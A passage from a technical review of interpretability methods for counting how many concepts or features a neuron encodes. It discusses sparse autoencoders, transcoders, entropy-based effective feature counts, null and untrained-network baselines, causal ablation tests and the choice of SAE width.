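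A coefficient is also more likely to reach a given threshold by chance in a narrower layer. Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script has a coefficient of at least 0.1, or a share of at least 1%, on 27 of 512 neurons. A random direction in this layer would reach 0.1 on about 12 neurons, so much of the count could be noise. In a layer with 2,048 neurons, a random direction would hardly ever reach 0.1 on any neuron. Any count of this kind should therefore be compared with the count for random directions of the same dimension.

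A threshold on the raw weights is also unreliable if the decoder's columns differ in length. Because of a bug, Nanda's training code did not reset the columns to length one. This doesn't directly affect shares, because their formula divides by the squared length.

### Counting only close matches

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) use a much stricter criterion in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They mostly study transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. Each transcoder latent, like each neuron, has one direction for reading the input and one for writing the output. A latent matches a neuron if each of its directions has a cosine similarity above about 0.7 with the neuron's corresponding direction, which means that roughly half or more of its squared length lies along the neuron's direction.

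In a transcoder with 262,000 latents for Google's language model Gemma 3 4B, neurons that matched at least one latent matched a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5. The median is 2 because each sign of a neuron's activation usually has its own latent. The neuron responds to roughly the sum of its two input weight vectors when σ(g)u is large and positive, and to roughly their difference when it is large and negative. These directions are almost perpendicular, so the two signs can indicate quite different inputs.

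The number of matches depends only weakly on dictionary size, unlike the top-neuron count. When Shabalin and Piotrowski increased the dictionary from 32,000 to 1 million latents, the number of latents that matched a neuron rose from 8,100 to a peak of 14,200 at 256,000 latents, then fell to 11,500. In layer 22, the share of neurons with at least one match rose from 78% to 93% at 256,000 latents and then levelled off.

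However, this method counts only latents that almost copy a neuron. It leaves out features spread over many neurons, as most should be under superposition. We can therefore infer little from a median of 2 about how many features a neuron takes part in. The method is also of little use in the early layers, where such matches are rare.

The same experiments suggest that the latents near neuron 703 may be unusual. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily one can tell apart the texts that activate different neurons or transcoder latents of Gemma 3 4B. Neurons did about as well as latents on texts with the strongest activations, but clearly worse on texts from the whole range of activations. Being close to a single neuron evidently doesn't make a latent hard to interpret in general.

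### Effective features in a whole layer

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate features per neuron for a whole layer. They ignore the decoder weights and look at how much the SAE uses each latent. If zᵢ(t) is the activation of latent i on token t, the latent's share of total activation is

pᵢ = Σₜ zᵢ(t) / Σⱼ Σₜ zⱼ(t)

They then calculate the entropy of these shares, which is higher the more evenly the activation is distributed, and from it the number of effective features F:

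H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = e^H

Dividing F by the number of neurons N gives features per neuron.

Suppose that four latents on a layer with two neurons have total activations of 400, 200, 100 and 100. Their shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so

H = 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 2 × 0.125 ln 8 ≈ 1.213

F = e^1.213 ≈ 3.36

and F/N is about 1.68. If all four latents had equal shares, F would be 4 and F/N would be 2. If one latent had almost all of the activation, F would be close to 1.

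Entropy gives little weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active. For example, if 100 latents share 99% of the activation equally and 1,000 others share the remaining 1%, F is only about 108, although 1,100 latents are in use. This keeps large numbers of nearly useless latents, such as the rare ones in Nanda's SAE, from inflating F. But F would also hardly change if the model learned many rare concepts, so it is a poor way to check whether a layer represents rare but dangerous topics.

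Feature splitting, where several narrow latents replace one broader latent, still raises the entropy-based count F. If a latent with share p splits into two equal halves, H rises by p ln 2, and F is multiplied by 2^p. Splitting the largest latent in the example multiplies F by √2 and raises F/N from 1.68 to 2.38. If every latent splits into two equal halves, F doubles.

The shares are also comparable only if all decoder columns have the same length. If they don't, one should first multiply each activation by the length of its column.

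Other formulas give different numbers from the same shares. Counting every latent with any activation gives 4 in the example, and 1/Σᵢ pᵢ² gives 2.9. Bereska and colleagues prefer entropy for its mathematical properties. They first tried to identify latents that always occur together from the eigenvalues of the latents' covariance matrix, but gave this up because they expected an SAE on N neurons to yield at most N non-zero eigenvalues. The number can exceed N, however, because the encoder applies a ReLU. For example, if a single neuron's activation x can be positive or negative, the two latents ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) generally give two non-zero eigenvalues.

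### What F measures

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. This isn't literally true. In their example, a network might have 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones, because most features are rarely active. Fifty neurons have room for only 50 perpendicular directions, so some of the 1,000 features would interfere when active together.

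This also affects how we interpret F/N. If the network in this example has 100 neurons, F/N is 0.5, which means no superposition by their definition. But the network represents 1,000 features with 100 neurons, which is superposition in the usual sense. If the latents correspond to features of the model, a value above 1 is stronger evidence for superposition than a value below 1 is against it.

### Validation on toy models

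To test the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 networks of the kind used in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with 20 features, 5 neurons and different levels of sparsity. They took reference values for the amount of superposition from the networks' weights. They then trained SAEs with 40 latents on the activations and calculated F/N from the latents alone. The correlation with the reference values was 0.94.

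They also tried the older measure, the sum of squared weights divided by the number of neurons. It worked well on the toy models' weights but failed on the SAEs' weights, where it gave values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

A correlation of 0.94 shows that the measure ranks networks well by how much superposition they have, but not that its values are right, because an estimate that was always twice the true value would have a correlation of 1. The correlation fell when the sparsity penalty was extremely strong, when the dictionary was too small for all the features, and when the dictionary was so large that features split.

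### Does the count level off?

If larger SAEs keep finding more latents, F might grow without limit. Bereska and colleagues tested this on a network with 64 hidden neurons. The network receives three groups of four bits, along with an indicator that selects one group, and has to tell whether that group contains an odd number of ones. They varied the dictionary size from 32 to 1,024 latents and the sparsity penalty weight λ from 0.01 to 10.

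With λ at 0.1 or above, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With λ at 0.01, F kept growing over the whole range of dictionary sizes, which they attribute to feature splitting. With λ at 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

The plateau is evidence that F need not simply follow the number of latents, as the average top-neuron count does. But λ must be chosen before a plateau can be seen, and different choices can give different values of F. The network is also tiny, and its task has a small, known set of meaningful features. Language models may well have concepts at many levels of detail, in which case there is less reason to expect a plateau.

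### Dropout and other experiments

Experiments with dropout show why features per neuron and concepts per neuron are different quantities. Dropout sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training. In 2024 Marshall and Kirchner reported that it makes neurons more polysemantic, because the network has to store each feature on several neurons in case one of them is missing. But Bereska and colleagues found that F, and therefore F/N, fell steadily by up to 50% as they increased dropout, with the strongest effect in narrow networks.

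They suggest that storing each feature on more neurons leaves room for fewer features, which would make the two findings compatible. The mean number of features per neuron is F/N times the mean number of neurons per feature. If F halves while each feature spreads over three times as many neurons, the average neuron takes part in 1.5 times as many features as before. However, accuracy fell along with F, so the networks may also have represented fewer features because they learned the task less well.

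In two other tasks, reversing and sorting short sequences, F never clearly exceeded N. Bereska and colleagues started with networks that needed only about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting, then gradually reduced the number of dimensions the networks could use. For reversal, F/N rose from about 0.3 to 1. With further reductions, F fell with N and the networks eventually failed. Superposition theory predicts this if the features are active on most inputs, as Bereska and colleagues think they are in these tasks.

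They also tracked F in a network that learned addition modulo 53. The network first memorised its training examples and only later learned a rule that worked on new ones, an effect known as grokking. F dropped sharply when this happened. Over training, F had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, another measure of a model's complexity.

Their largest set of experiments used adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. If superposition makes networks vulnerable to such inputs, this training should reduce F. In image classifiers, F fell by up to 60% on ten-class tasks but often rose on two-class tasks, to at most about twice its original value. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers had up to four times as many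 as before.

### Effective features in Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues measured only one language model, the six-layer Pythia-70M. They ran 20,000 short texts through the model and used SAEs with 32,768 latents that Marks and colleagues had trained in 2024. F was highest for the MLPs and lowest for attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Among the MLPs, the second, labelled MLP 1, had the largest number of effective features.

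The paper gives two different effective feature counts for this MLP. The text reports that about 21,000 latents were active at least once and that F was 5,600, while the accompanying figure shows a peak of 10,000 effective features, or 20 per neuron. The appendix describes the data and the calculation but doesn't explain the difference.

The paper counts the 512 numbers in the MLP's output as neurons, not the MLP's 2,048 hidden neurons. The SAEs reconstruct this output, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. The distinction is easy to overlook. Neuronpedia's page *pythia-70m-deduped · 1-mlp-sm* describes an SAE of the same size for the same layer and lists it under "MLP Post", a name that often refers to the hidden neurons. The page's technical entry shows that this SAE also uses the MLP's output.

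The table divides each count for MLP 1 by both widths.

| What is counted | Count | Per output dimension (512) | Per hidden neuron (2,048) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All latents in the dictionary | 32,768 | 64 | 16 |
| Latents active at least once | 21,000 | 41 | 10.3 |
| Effective features, figure | 10,000 | 19.5 | 4.9 |
| Effective features, text | 5,600 | 10.9 | 2.7 |

The 20 features per neuron in the figure are therefore features per output dimension. These dimensions are part of the residual stream, which has no privileged axes, so they are not neurons in the usual sense. The same SAE has about 3 or 5 effective features per hidden neuron.

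Even these lower figures are not a proper estimate for the hidden neurons, because the SAE was trained on the MLP's output. That output is a compressed version of the neurons' activations, so the SAE can't find anything the compression removes. Nanda doubts that the output contains substantially different features, but a direct estimate would require an SAE trained on the 2,048 activations.

### Comparing layers and models

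Bereska and colleagues warn that F is suitable for comparisons but isn't a literal count of features. Broad latents can split into narrow ones in a larger SAE, some latents may have no role in the model, and a poor SAE can miss features. F also treats latents as independent, although many features occur together. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks only under identical SAE settings. Their finding that MLP 1 scores higher than other layers is therefore more credible than either figure, 5,600 or 10,000, as long as the SAEs are about equally good.

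The same λ can have different effects in layers whose activations differ in size. If all activations in a layer are c times as large, the squared error becomes c² times as large but the sum of the latents only c times, which has the same effect on training as dividing λ by c. If one layer's activations are ten times as large as another's, a λ of 0.1 acts like 0.01. In the parity experiment, F levelled off at one of these values and kept growing at the other. Researchers who compare layers should scale the activations to the same average size before training the SAEs.

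## Checking that a count is not an artefact of the method

Most methods for counting a neuron's concepts return a number even when there is nothing to count. PRISM finds five groups in any set of texts, and assigning each SAE latent to its top neuron gives the same average number of latents per neuron whether the decoder weights are random or trained. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the count on other texts and comparing it with the count for meaningless data. For the concepts that remain, they can test whether the neuron affects the model's output and whether the concepts are unrelated.

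### Changing the corpus

A neuron may seem to encode one concept in one corpus and a different concept in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied the vector that the last layer of BERT, an early language model, produces for a special token at the start of a sentence. They treated each coordinate of this vector as a neuron and, in each of four corpora, looked for patterns in the sentences that activated it most strongly. Within one corpus, a neuron often seemed to encode a single simple concept. But neuron 221, for example, seemed to encode different concepts in different corpora, and neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

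Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and trace it to two causes. First, any common corpus contains only a narrow range of possible English sentences, so it occupies a small region of activation space. Second, sentences that are close together in this space tend to be similar. The sentences furthest along a direction all lie at the same edge of the region, so they usually have something in common. Another corpus occupies a different region, and the sentences at its edge may share a quite different theme. The true number of concepts therefore needn't be 1 or 2.5, and a fifth corpus might well have added more patterns.

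*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion, partly because its examples come from The Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of these datasets. Counting datasets this way is easy and reveals neurons whose examples all come from just one. However, a neuron that fires on chess notation in one dataset and legal Latin in another would also pass this check.

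A count can also depend on which texts are in the sample. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tests this with a bootstrap. It draws many new datasets at random from the original one, with replacement, and identifies the neuron's concept in each. The share of datasets that yield a given concept shows how stable it is. For example, if 3 of 1,000 texts contain a concept and the method needs at least three examples to record it, only about 58% of the new datasets would yield that concept.

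Drawing texts with replacement is unsuitable for methods that cluster texts, because it produces copies of the same text, which form a tight group of their own. Drawing half of the texts without replacement avoids this. Neither way of sampling can reveal a concept that is missing from the original corpus.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measured how much more the mix of texts can matter than chance variation in which texts are sampled. The study covers 188 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop, in the code model OpenCoder-1.5B. For each element, one set of prompts contains it and a second set contains the same word in another role, such as "for" in a comment. Wilam measured a neuron's response to the element itself as the difference between its mean activations on the two sets, divided by the usual spread of its activations on ordinary code.

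Wilam generated the prompts twice, with different variable names and surrounding code, and measured the distance between the two resulting lists of neuron responses:

d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is their cosine similarity. This distance serves as the unit of noise. When Wilam changed the proportions of the different kinds of surrounding code, the responses moved by a median of 2.34 such units. If the two original lists had a cosine similarity of 0.98, for example, a shift of this size would reduce it to 0.89. Wilam measures responses to one concept at a time and doesn't count concepts per neuron, but a count could have the same problem. It might be stable across samples from one corpus and still change when the corpus does.

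### Comparing with a null

A null is a dataset or model from which researchers have deliberately removed the structure they are looking for. They run the whole method on it and compare the results. Different nulls catch different errors:

| Null | What a similar count would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random texts, or the neuron's activations shuffled among texts | The method finds concepts in any set of texts |
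| Random directions in the same layer | The neuron is no more meaningful than other directions |
| The same network with random weights | The count comes from the text and the architecture, not from training |

Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for 80% of neurons, 82% of random directions and 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The low figure for random sentences shows that the readers didn't see patterns everywhere. But neurons did no better than random directions, so finding a pattern was not evidence that a particular neuron had a special role. The vectors they studied came from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so this result is less surprising than it would be for MLP neurons. MLP neurons could do better than random directions, but researchers need to test this for the layer they study.

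Shuffling is especially useful when testing a neuron against a list of concepts. If each of 100 concepts has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, a neuron that encodes none of them will appear to encode 5 on average. To keep the chance of counting any concept falsely below about 5%, each concept's score should exceed 99.95% of the scores from shuffled activations. Estimating that cut-off takes at least 2,000 shuffles.

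In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) built nulls into a score for neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each neuron, they sort the 50 image patches that activate it most strongly into two to five clusters. They then score how well the clusters separate, how well they match the images' class labels, and how clearly a model that matches images with text can name the clusters. They compare each score with its own null, convert it to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is chance, and multiply the three values. A neuron at chance on all three gets 0.125.

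This index separates real neurons from the null with a reported AUROC of 0.987 in the later of two layers and 0.940 in the earlier one. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real neuron scores higher than a randomly chosen null. The text also gives 0.599 for the later layer, which is probably an error, since the introduction gives about 0.99.

The null for cluster separation has a more serious problem, because Gupta and Kumar create it by randomly rotating the patches' embeddings, which leaves all distances unchanged. The clusters should separate exactly as well after the rotation, yet the reported AUROC for this score is 1.000 in the later layer. Perhaps the code did something else, or the score reflects small differences between runs of the clustering algorithm. Clustering 50 randomly chosen patches would be a better null.

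The index is also sensitive to the number of patches. Neuron rankings based on 40 and 50 patches had a correlation of only about 0.42. Most high-scoring neurons had two or three clusters, but the method can't return fewer than two, so these figures are not reliable counts of concepts.

### Untrained networks

Even an untrained network can seem to contain interpretable features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of these models with random weights, and on a control in which a token received a new random vector each time it occurred.

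The researchers then had a language model write an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, and tested how well each explanation identified the tokens that activate its latent. In many settings, latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models.

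One reason may be that text is already made up of many rare items, such as words, and a random network preserves much of this structure. Many latents from the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is 0 if the latent fires on only one token and higher if it fires on many. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks but not in random ones. Accurate labels therefore don't show that a model has learned anything, but the type of concept may still differ between trained and random networks.

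This problem is older than SAEs. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recount that many early probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. SAEs can also score well with little learning. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept parts of SAEs at or near random values, their interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87.

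An untrained network won't necessarily give a lower count of concepts per neuron than a trained one. A neuron with random input weights will probably respond to arbitrary tokens, so a careful method might find many unrelated concepts in it. If a trained neuron has five concepts and an untrained one has eight, training has made the neuron more selective, although it is still polysemantic. The trained network's count alone can't show whether training added or removed concepts.

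### Changing the neuron's activation

A neuron can respond to a concept without affecting what the model does with it. To test this for a count of four concepts, researchers need four separate tests, one for each concept:

1. Collect new texts with the concept that activate the neuron.
2. Replace the neuron's activation with its average on ordinary text.
3. Measure how much the model's loss or its predicted probabilities change.
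4. Repeat this for other neurons in the layer that are about equally active on these texts.

The concept passes if the neuron has a clearly larger effect than the comparison neurons.

Averaging the effect of removing a neuron across all its concepts would hide which of them it matters for. Suppose that removing the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean raises the loss by 0.20 on Korean text and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.05 if a quarter of the test texts are Korean, but 0.004 if 2% are. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* warns about this dependence on the choice of dataset.

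Published tests of single neurons have had mixed results. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL by intervening on the neurons, and found that even the most confident explanations had little or no causal effect. By contrast, removing the French neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found mainly harmed predictions on French text.

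*TopK Language Models* (2025) raised the activation of single neurons instead of removing them. Raising a neuron labelled "energy" made the model write about energy, but each neuron had only one label, so this doesn't show whether a neuron affects several concepts. The method is also poorly suited to testing that, because an MLP neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, whichever concept triggered it. Later layers need information from other neurons to tell the concepts apart. Removing the neuron while the model processes texts about each concept preserves that information.

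Gupta and Kumar's causal test covers only what activates the neuron, and didn't measure the classifier's output. They took the patch of an image that activated a neuron most strongly and replaced it with other patches. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, but a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. We wouldn't expect this difference if the neuron responded equally well to both clusters regardless of the rest of the image.

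The effects of single neurons may be too small to detect without many texts. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, removing about 50 neurons at a time changed the model's output distribution only slightly. Another experiment in the same paper removed groups of 142 neurons in GPT-2 and measured perplexity on sentences with two meanings of a word:

| Neurons removed | Change for meaning A | Change for meaning B |
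|---|---|---|
| Selective for meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Similar activation for both meanings | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Removing the neurons selective for meaning B clearly affected one meaning more than the other. The result for meaning A is less convincing because removing random neurons changed perplexity by a similar amount, though in the opposite direction.

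A neuron may encode a concept even if changing the neuron doesn't affect the output, because other neurons can carry the same information. It is therefore best to report both the number of concepts the neuron responds to and the number for which it affects the output.

### Are the concepts really unrelated?

A neuron's responses to two concepts can pass all of these tests and still have a common cause, such as a shared word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* examined this with 407 ambiguous words and nine models with up to 70 billion parameters. Sentences that shared a word but not its meaning activated more similar sets of neurons than sentences that shared a meaning but not the word. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for sentences with a shared word and 0.076 for sentences with a shared meaning.

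When the researchers corrected a standard polysemanticity score to account for shared words, between 6.5% and 10.4% of the neurons flagged in GPT-2 no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound, because the correction covers only the 50 neurons that respond most reliably to each word. To check a particular neuron, one can write texts that express each concept without the shared word and see whether the neuron still fires.

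Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, suggests that a neuron responding to two concepts may be computing a relation between them. In a hypothetical example, a neuron responds to both "late" and "party" because it represents "fashionable". With "late" and "meeting", the relation might be "problematic". On this view, counting such a neuron as encoding two unrelated concepts would be a mistake.

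This can be tested by comparing texts that contain both words, only one of them, or neither. The interaction is the activation for both, minus the activations for each word alone, plus the activation for neither. These invented neurons show what to look for:

| Neuron | Neither | "Late" only | "Party" only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the two words | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
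| Adds them up, with an offset of −2 and a ReLU | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Responds only to the combination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Only the third neuron clearly represents a relation. The second responds to each word alone, and its interaction is positive only because of its offset.

Claflin's experiments study an SAE on a layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, not single neurons. A second model predicts the SAE's errors from the SAE's latents. It reduced the error by 23%, but 95.5% of the improvement came from its linear part, which doesn't combine latents with each other. In a version that trained both models together, the nonlinear part achieved 16.5% of the improvement by itself. Changing one feature derived from combinations of latents also had a non-additive effect on the language model's preference for formal and emotional words (p = 0.027). Some combinations of latents may therefore matter to the language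 model, but the results don't show that they explain most polysemantic neurons.

The best reply to the relational view is that many of the concepts a polysemantic neuron responds to hardly ever occur together. Few texts contain both Korean and an HTTP request, so a neuron that fires on each separately can rarely compute a relation between them.

Another objection is that neurons described as polysemantic often encode one simple concept that several complex ones share. For example, a neuron for "steel structure" might fire on texts about bridges, ships and towers. A researcher could count three concepts, but the neuron would encode only one, which the model combines with others to represent a particular bridge.

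This is a good reason not to count every topic as a separate concept, and it probably applies to some neurons that researchers call polysemantic. But an imaginative reader can find a common theme in almost any two topics, so a proposed theme needs the kind of test that ruled out sleekness as the theme of the neuron that responds to cats and cars. A neuron for steel structures, for instance, should also fire on texts about oil rigs but not on texts about wooden bridges. It is hard to think of a theme that would pass such a test for the neuron that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

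### What a published count should state

Wilam argues that a reading of a neuron is a measurement only if it states which population of inputs it covers, how much it varies when researchers draw new inputs, and what evidence shows that it comes from the model. Comparisons between stages of training should also state the smallest change that the method can detect. A published count of concepts or features should include:

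- the model, the layer and the exact unit, such as an MLP neuron or a component of the residual stream
- how the researchers chose the neurons, and how the counts are distributed around the average
- the corpus, its size and the range of activations they sampled
- the rule for when two concepts are distinct, with counts at several thresholds
- how much the count changes with a new sample and with a different corpus
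- the count that the same procedure gives for random texts, random directions and an untrained network
- the number of concepts for which changing the neuron affects the model's output
- for features per neuron, the SAE's dictionary size and sparsity, and the number of neurons by which the researchers divided

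## Choosing the width and sparsity of a sparse autoencoder

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose its width, which is the number of latents, and how many latents may be active on a token. The expansion factor is the width divided by the dimension of the activations. If the neurons in a layer encode five concepts each, the SAE does not necessarily need five latents per neuron, which would be an expansion factor of five.

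The inference fails because a feature that extends over several neurons adds one to the count of each of them. Rearranging the identity between the two counts gives

F = N × (mean concepts per neuron) / (mean neurons per feature)

For a layer with 2,048 neurons and five concepts on each, the number of features depends heavily on how widely they spread:

| Neurons per feature | Features in the layer (F) | F/N |
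|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,240 | 5 |
| 2 | 5,120 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 379 | 0.19 |

The last row assumes 27 neurons per feature, the number for the Arabic script latent that Bricken and colleagues examined. If each feature involved ten neurons, an SAE with five latents per neuron would have ten times as many latents as the layer has features.

Calculating an SAE's width from the number of concepts per neuron therefore also requires the mean number of neurons per feature, measured with the same cut-off for small contributions. Researchers usually measure this mean by training an SAE, but they have to choose that SAE's width first. The calculation also depends on whether each concept corresponds to one feature and how many latents the SAE will use for each feature, which is often not one.

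The expansion factor also depends on which activations the SAE reconstructs. An SAE with 10,240 latents has an expansion factor of 5 if it reconstructs 2,048 hidden neurons, but 20 if it reconstructs a 512-dimensional MLP output.

### What wider SAEs find

Bricken and colleagues saw feature splitting when they trained SAEs of different widths on the same 512 neurons. The smallest, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

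One of the three base64 latents fires mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text. The difference between letters and digits matters for prediction because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a token that ends in a digit is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The digit latent raises the probability of further digits much less than the letter latent does. A split can therefore reflect a real difference in what the model computes, even if a reader would count only one concept.

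Bricken and colleagues suspect that there is an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small SAE summarises each cluster with a few broad latents. If so, finding the right number of latents matters less than it seems to, because each width gives a usable description at its own level of detail. But they also saw latents from one SAE both split and merge to form the latents of the next, so their latents don't form a simple hierarchy across widths.

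In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger SAEs only describe the same features as smaller SAEs in more detail. They inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacks, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the combined SAE represents the same information twice, and the latent can instead replace similar latents in the smaller SAE.

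Sorting the larger SAE's latents by their cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller SAE avoids testing every combination, which would take too long. For GPT-2 small, most latents with a similarity below 0.7 reduced the error when added to the smaller SAE. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in one with 768, so the smaller SAE had missed some features altogether. One of these latents fires on "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of about 0.3.

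The error also kept falling as width increased. The table shows some of the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small:

| Latents | Expansion factor | Active latents per token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 1 | 35 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 4 | 42 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 16 | 44 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 64 | 42 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 128 | 44 | 1.14 |

The last doubling still reduced the error by 6%, so these figures offer no obvious place to stop.

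### Scaling to millions of latents

The best-known study of how reconstruction improves with width dates from 2024. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on GPT-4's residual stream, the largest with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. For SAEs that keep only the k largest of M latents on each token, they fitted the formula

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln M − 0.042 ln k ln M) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

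where an error of 1 corresponds to always predicting the average activation. The second term doesn't depend on M, so no increase in width removes it. With k = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 for 131,000 latents and 0.30 for 16 million, of which 0.20 comes from the second term. Increasing the width more than a hundredfold reduces the error by less than a third.

Larger SAEs also need more training. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as M^0.65. Since the computation per token is roughly proportional to M, doubling the width roughly triples the total computation.

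Whether 16 million latents were enough depends on the metric. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction gave the loss expected of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. On an older scale, where setting the activations to zero counts as 0% and leaving them unchanged counts as 100%, the same SAE scored 98.2%. The second figure looks much better because zeroing the residual stream damages the model severely.

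A low reconstruction error can't show that a width is right. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every possible activation vector perfectly by giving each its own latent. This SAE would reveal nothing about the features these vectors share.

Wider SAEs may also put many of their extra latents on features they already represent. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as allocating latents to features. If each feature is either on or off, the best use of M latents is to assign one to each of the M most common features, so increasing the width adds rarer and rarer features.

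However, some features have several dimensions. For example, GPT-2 appears to represent the days of the week in a circle. A few latents can cover a circle roughly, but dozens that each cover a short arc give a slightly lower loss. If covering another arc lowers the loss more than representing a rare new feature would, the autoencoder will use its next latent for the circle.

Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature represented by n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to M, its total number of latents. If β is smaller than α, the number grows as M^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds five times as many features. In one simulation, in which only the most common feature had several dimensions, an SAE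 with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. SAEs trained on points from the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions had a β of about 0.05. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Real features vary in strength, so Michaud and colleagues consider this result the best argument that the problem may not arise in practice. Covering a low-dimensional feature with many latents should also produce near-duplicates, but they found few among the active latents of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

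The paper's estimate from real SAEs, that α is between 0.5 and 0.7, seems to contain a mistake. It is based on two SAEs in which the frequencies of the latents fell with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. The paper's formula gives the exponent as −(1+α), which would make α negative and favour the harmless case. Neither estimate is reliable, however, because the frequencies of latents may differ from those of the model's features.

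### Why no width is plainly correct

Training rewards an SAE for using few latents at once, and this can make it combine features that the model represents separately. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one to represent the same square.

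Training favours combined latents, such as one for "blue square", because they reduce the sparsity penalty. Suppose that "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length one. Two separate latents with a value of 1 each incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the blue square equally well with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of features. For example, 30 colours and 30 shapes need 60 separate latents but 900 combined ones.

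Feature absorption has a similar cause. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes it as a way for SAEs to become sparser by mixing features that form a hierarchy. For example, whenever the "Canada" feature is active, so is the "country" feature. An SAE can add the "country" direction to its Canada latent and leave its country latent inactive on that word, even though the country latent seems to represent countries in general.

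Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script has a gap that looks similar, though they don't attribute it to absorption. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another Arabic-script latent fired on exactly those instances. Someone who monitored only the first latent would miss these tokens.

Leask and colleagues looked for combined features in a real model by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents and the meta-SAE had 2,304, about four of which were active for each direction. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of such parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared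 with 20% by chance.

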